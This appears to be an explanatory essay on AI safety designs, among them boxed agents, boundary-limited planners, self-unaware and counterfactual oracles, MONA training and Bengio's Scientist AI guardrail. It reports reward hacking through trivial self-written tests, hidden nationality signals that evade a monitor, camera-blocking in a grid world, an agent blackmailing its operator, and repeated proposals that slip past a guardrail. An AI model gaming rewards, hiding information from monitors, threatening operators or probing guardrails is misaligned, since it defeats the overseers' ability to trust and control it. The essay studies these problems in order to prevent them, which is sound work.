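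Cohen and colleagues call a model *benign* if the rewards it predicts do not depend on outside events that the current episode's actions have caused. They prove that

lim (β → 0) P(from some episode on, the agent's most probable model is always benign) = 1

So by making the penalty severe enough, the designers can bring the probability that the agent eventually stops having outside ambitions as close to 1 as they like. There is also a proof that, in the long run, the agent earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who chooses its actions in some early episodes. The agent consults the mentor less often as it has less to learn.

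The proofs rest on strong assumptions. The true environment and the mentor's true policy have to be among those the agent considers. The agent therefore has to simulate the entire world many times over, which makes it far too slow to build. The safety result also assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory during an episode than the true model. Cohen and colleagues found that successful agents on a public leaderboard of learning tasks used more memory in larger environments, but this supports the assumption only in a very general way.

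The theorem also doesn't specify how long "eventually" is. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would quickly learn that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. That is plausible, but early on a severe penalty favours models that use little memory, and these may predict the operator badly for many episodes.

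Another objection, which Cohen and colleagues raise themselves, is blackmail. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward, and it would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards. They reply that the agent can only cause such damage through the operator, who can prevent it by doing nothing outside. This works if the operator recognises the threat and is willing to discard the episode's answer. But people run the agent because they want to use its answers, and the agent gains nothing by making those answers safe to use after the door opens.

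### Optimising inside a boundary

The sealed room is a physical box, but designers could also draw a box inside the agent's model. One proposal starts with a causal model in which every variable has a location. The designers mark off a region with a boundary that all influences between inside and outside must pass through. The variables on this boundary form what statisticians call a *Markov blanket*. The designers then replace everything inside the region with a short program that describes how the region should behave. The planner looks for actions that would make the real region match the program.

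For the data centre, the region could be the plant room. The program might take in warm water, send out cold water and draw no more than 900 kilowatts. The planner could know a lot about pumps and refrigerants, and the wider model could include the staff, but frightening them would not make the plant room match the program more closely.

A plan can still do harm by sending something the program doesn't mention across the boundary. If the program covers only water and electricity, venting refrigerant into the street doesn't count against the plan. A fusion plant described only as something that turns water into electricity and helium could leak radiation, or could turn out to be a battery next to a leaking helium cylinder. Defenders of the proposal would divide the work into small tasks and have people check each one. Critics answer that anyone supervising the planner has to rule out every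 senseless plan, when doing the job themselves would take only one sensible plan.

The designers could reduce this burden by listing what may cross the boundary instead of what may not. The program for the plant room could specify that only clean air leaves through the vents and nothing else crosses. A real plant room also gives off heat and vibration and needs deliveries, so the designers would have to choose a tolerance for each. That seems manageable for a plant room but much harder for a company. The proposal also assumes that the model is neatly divided into local variables that people understand, which large learned models usually aren't.

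### Asking for a likely scenario

*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* describes an oracle that models almost the whole world but has no knowledge of itself. Its users ask for scenarios rather than plans. To find a cure for cancer, they ask for the least improbable scenario in which somebody discovers one within ten years. The oracle might describe a scientist who combines two existing therapies, and the users could then try that combination themselves.

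This query selects a scenario for its probability, not for how well the cure works, so the oracle isn't searching for the most extreme way to reach a goal. It can still return an outside shortcut. Suppose the best cooling schedule cuts the data centre's electricity use by only 7%, and users ask for the most probable scenario in which it falls by 10%. The answer will involve the servers, and may well be that a large customer leaves.

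Byrnes considered a worse case in which the oracle describes how cancer disappears but leaves out that the cause is a plague that kills everyone. Byrnes proposed checking that the scenario isn't wildly improbable and asking follow-up questions, such as what the treatment does to lifespan. The answers might be wrong, but Byrnes did not expect them to be manipulative.

If the oracle is used more than once, its data will come to include information about the oracle itself. After it has helped to cure cancer, the internet will be full of stories about it. If users then ask about Alzheimer's disease, the most likely scenario may be that scientists consult the famous oracle and follow its advice. The oracle would have to predict its own answer, and would do so imperfectly. Byrnes therefore suggested asking only about discoveries by people who have no access to an AI oracle.

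Holtman describes a *counterfactual oracle* with a similar restriction built in. It chooses its answer in a planning world where nobody reads the answer, so it gains nothing from a self-fulfilling prediction. In the intensive-care example, where a predicted risk above 70% triggers extra care, such an oracle would report a 90% risk of death, which is the patient's risk if nobody acts on the prediction and the figure the doctors need.

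Rohin Shah objected in a comment that nobody knew how to build such an oracle. Shah argued that a system that affects the world can often predict the world better if it knows about its own effects. Byrnes had given a future language model and an algorithm resembling the human neocortex as examples of self-unaware systems. Shah thought that both could become self-aware, and pointed out that the second sounded like a description of people.

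Byrnes replied that a dangerous oracle needs to know both what it is doing, for example that it has just written a 0 to a register, and how that affects the world, so removing either kind of knowledge would be enough. One commenter preferred to remove the second kind by cleaning all traces of the oracle from its data, but had little hope that this would work. The commenter had once helped anonymise customer data to a legal standard, and colleagues later found they could still narrow each record down to about three people. Byrnes preferred to remove the first kind, perhaps by labelling some variables as self-knowledge and keeping them separate from the world model. That could work if programmers wrote the variables themselves, but in a large neural network nobody can tell which numbers to label. Byrnes's own later doubts also support Shah's objection.

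### Rewarding one step at a time

MONA, which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, is a training method from Google DeepMind. It leaves an agent's knowledge alone and changes what training rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn to do something on Monday that makes cheating possible on Friday. With MONA, training at each step maximises only

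r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

The first term is the immediate reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. The second is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, and it must not depend on what actually happens later. The agent can still learn to act with foresight, but that foresight has to come from the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary learner has a control incentive over all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has a control incentive only over the current state, reward and approval. They tested MONA in three small environments.

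In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The tests earned a reward for being correct, even if they covered very little. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests that poor code could pass. With MONA, it received a lower measured reward, but its code did better on separate, more thorough tests.

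In another experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always matched the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with suspicion. The MONA model did about as well as anyone could without knowing the nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the ordinary model for mentioning nationality, and it still conveyed nationality through tone. They think the model was already inclined not to mention nationality, so the monitor may have had little to do with how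 the model hid the information.

The third environment was a version of Armstrong's grid world, in which an agent can block a camera and then push a second box into the hole. Farquhar and colleagues found that a one-step planner with good approval pushed in one box as intended, while planners that looked further ahead blocked the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the rates for neural networks from Farquhar and colleagues' released data, and adds pilot runs in which a trained classifier supplied the approval.

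| Training method | Runs that blocked the camera and scored twice | Runs that did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best pilot run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is only weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Its agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. It seldom pushed even one box into the hole, so it had little chance to learn to cheat with two.

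Cheating came back in the loan task when Farquhar and colleagues based their approval of each summary on how well a fixed copy of the model then decided the loan. The summaries soon conveyed the applicant's nationality again, because the approval now rewarded whatever helped the copy. MONA also can't prevent a cheat that takes a single step, such as code that just lists the expected answers, and it leaves the agent with an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making the steps small enough for people to judge and adding other kinds of oversight.

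MONA also misses some good plans. AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to experts, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. An engineer might reject a strange cooling schedule that would have saved the full 7%. Farquhar and colleagues thought this loss was too great for the systems of early 2025, but recommended the method for future systems whose strategies people can't evaluate.

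Farquhar and colleagues also discuss a method of approval that comes close to sandboxed planning. The overseer lets the agent finish the task in a simulator and approves the action according to the simulated result. Like a sandboxed planner, the agent gains nothing from shortcuts outside the simulator. They call this better than nothing, but think it loses most of MONA's benefits because the agent can still learn long and incomprehensible strategies that exploit the simulator.

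### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it, and could help researchers or act as a guardrail for AI agents. Bengio founded an organisation called LawZero in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

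*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in more detail. Its main part is a Predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed body of evidence. Before training, another program labels the evidence. If a website claims that a pump is safe, the record becomes "this website claimed that the pump is safe", and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the pump is safe. This is meant to make the Predictor treat people's goals and lies as facts to explain, instead of imitating them.

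Training must also be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that it uses only the fixed evidence and the Predictor's starting assumptions, and never rewards a prediction for what happened after somebody read it. This rules out the feedback that favoured flattering projects and self-fulfilling predictions. Unlike Byrnes's oracle, the Predictor may know about itself and forecast the effects of its own answers. Its safety depends on having no preference among those effects.

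A guardrail decides whether to release an answer or allow an action by comparing the predicted odds of harm with the odds if the system does nothing. Suppose the chance of harm is 1% if the action goes ahead and 0.1% if it doesn't. The odds are then about ten times higher with the action, so their natural logarithms differ by 2.3. If the designers set the limit on this difference at 2, the guardrail blocks the action.

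Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that is dangerous behind this guardrail. To cause a disaster, the Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They assume that such coordinated errors are rare among the Predictors that training could produce, and argue that training does not favour them. If a disaster required 50 independent underestimates, each with a 10% probability, the chance of all 50 would be one in 10⁵⁰.

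But the errors might not be independent. If a single flaw could cause all 50 and had a probability of one in 1,000, the chance of disaster would also be at least one in 1,000. Consequence-invariant training removes one reason for such a flaw to develop, but the Predictor could still miss a whole class of dangers because there is little evidence about them. Bengio and colleagues measure safety against what the evidence supports, and their argument does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. They also specify what the labelling program has to do but do not provide a finished version.

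*AI Safety* (September 2026) presents Scientist AI as one part of a larger safety system. An agent might propose a software patch, for example, and the Predictor would estimate what could go wrong. Independent checks and operational controls would cover the rest. In November, Be Giant reported that Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, was still building the system.

The Predictor's errors become more dangerous when an agent searches for plans that the guardrail will allow. Suppose the data-centre company asks such an agent for a 10% cut in electricity use. Every plan that achieves this interferes with the servers' work, so an accurate guardrail would block them all. If the guardrail wrongly clears one harmful plan in 1,000, an agent that keeps proposing new ones will get one through after about 1,000 attempts on average, even without any deception by the agent or the Predictor. The company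 could prevent most of these failures by stopping the agent after a few rejections and having an engineer review the request.
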